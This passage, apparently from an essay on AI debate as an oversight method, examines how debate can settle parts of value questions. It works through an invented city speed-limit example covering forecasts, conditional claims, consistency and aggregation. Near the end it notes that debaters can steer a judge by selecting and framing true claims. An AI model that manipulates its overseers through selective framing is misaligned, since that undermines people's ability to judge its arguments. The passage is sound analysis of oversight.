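The protocol also favours some moral theories over others. Suppose the test of a new law is whether it benefits most of the people it affects, and Alice says it benefits two thirds of them. Then ρ is about 4, as in the example of the published papers, however many people the law affects. If the test is whether the law wrongs nobody, ρ equals the number of people it affects. Developers who chose the protocol for its efficiency would make it easier to defend a law by counting the people it benefits than by showing that it respects everyone's rights.

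Doubly-efficient debate does not have this bias, but Bob then has to examine every constraint himself, which may be impossible when the law affects a million people.

### Lowering a speed limit

Debate can still settle parts of many value questions. In an invented example, a city is considering lowering its speed limit from 50 to 30 kilometres per hour. Each year, the lower limit would prevent 12 serious injuries and add 300,000 hours to drivers' journeys. It would also make the streets quieter for 20,000 residents.

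The forecasts are factual claims. Alice can divide the 300,000 hours among districts and then streets, and Bob can dispute any part of the total. The number of injuries is harder to establish because it depends on studies that may share assumptions, but there is still a correct answer.

Debate can also certify conditional claims, which state what follows if one accepts certain weights. Suppose a quieter year is worth 5 hours of delay to each resident, or 100,000 hours in all. The lower limit is then better if one serious injury outweighs more than

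(300,000 − 100,000) / 12 ≈ 16,667 hours of delay.

Alice can therefore defend the claim that the lower limit is better if an injury outweighs 40,000 hours. At that figure, its benefits are worth 12 × 40,000 + 100,000 = 580,000 hours, against a loss of 300,000. The claim is fairly stable, since it would still hold if the limit prevented only half as many injuries. People can agree that the claim is true without accepting the figure of 40,000.

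Conditional claims are useful even to people who cannot put an exact number on an injury. If a judge thinks the right figure is between 20,000 and 60,000 hours, the lower limit wins across the whole range. If the range is 10,000 to 30,000, the debate shows that the verdict depends on where in that range the figure falls, which the judge has not decided.

Debaters can also test consistency. Suppose the city installed traffic lights last year that each year prevent three serious injuries and delay drivers by a total of 90,000 hours. It accepted 30,000 hours of delay for each injury prevented. If it now refuses to accept 16,667 hours per injury, Alice can ask how the two cases differ. Someone who believes in principles may demand a principle that separates them, while a particularist may be satisfied with a reason that applies only here. Debate can expose the mismatch, but it can't show which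 decision was the mistake.

| Part of the question | What debate can contribute |
|---|---|
| How many injuries, hours and residents? | It can test the forecasts, as far as the evidence allows |
| Which option wins, given certain weights? | It can certify the answer |
| Does the decision fit earlier ones? | It can expose a mismatch |
| How much delay does an injury outweigh? | It can offer arguments, but the judge must decide |
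| Which losses count at all? | It can offer arguments, but the judge must decide |
| Is privacy a cost or a right? | It can offer arguments, but the judge must decide |

The last two rows concern the form of the aggregator, not just its weights. Suppose 60,000 of the 300,000 lost hours belong to drivers who already break the present limit. Some people would say that time gained by speeding does not count, just as an extorted promise does not. Excluding those hours reverses the verdict for a judge who values an injury at 15,000 hours, because the benefits are then worth 280,000 hours, which is less than the full 300,000 but more than the remaining 240,000. If the city needs cameras that record every passing car, some people will treat the loss of privacy as one more harm to weigh against the benefits, while others will say that no number of prevented injuries can justify it.

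The judge must make these decisions after listening to two skilled debaters. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not limit what else a debate conveys to the judge, because debaters can still choose which true claims to present and how to frame them.

After debate, the question of how much delay an injury outweighs is more precise, but perhaps no easier to answer. If the city has 200,000 drivers, the 300,000 hours of delay average an hour and a half per driver each year. A judge who gives priority to the largest individual loss would lower the limit without needing an exchange rate between delay and injury, because no driver loses anything comparable to a serious injury. But a judge who adds up gains and losses needs that rate, and it isn't in the forecasts.
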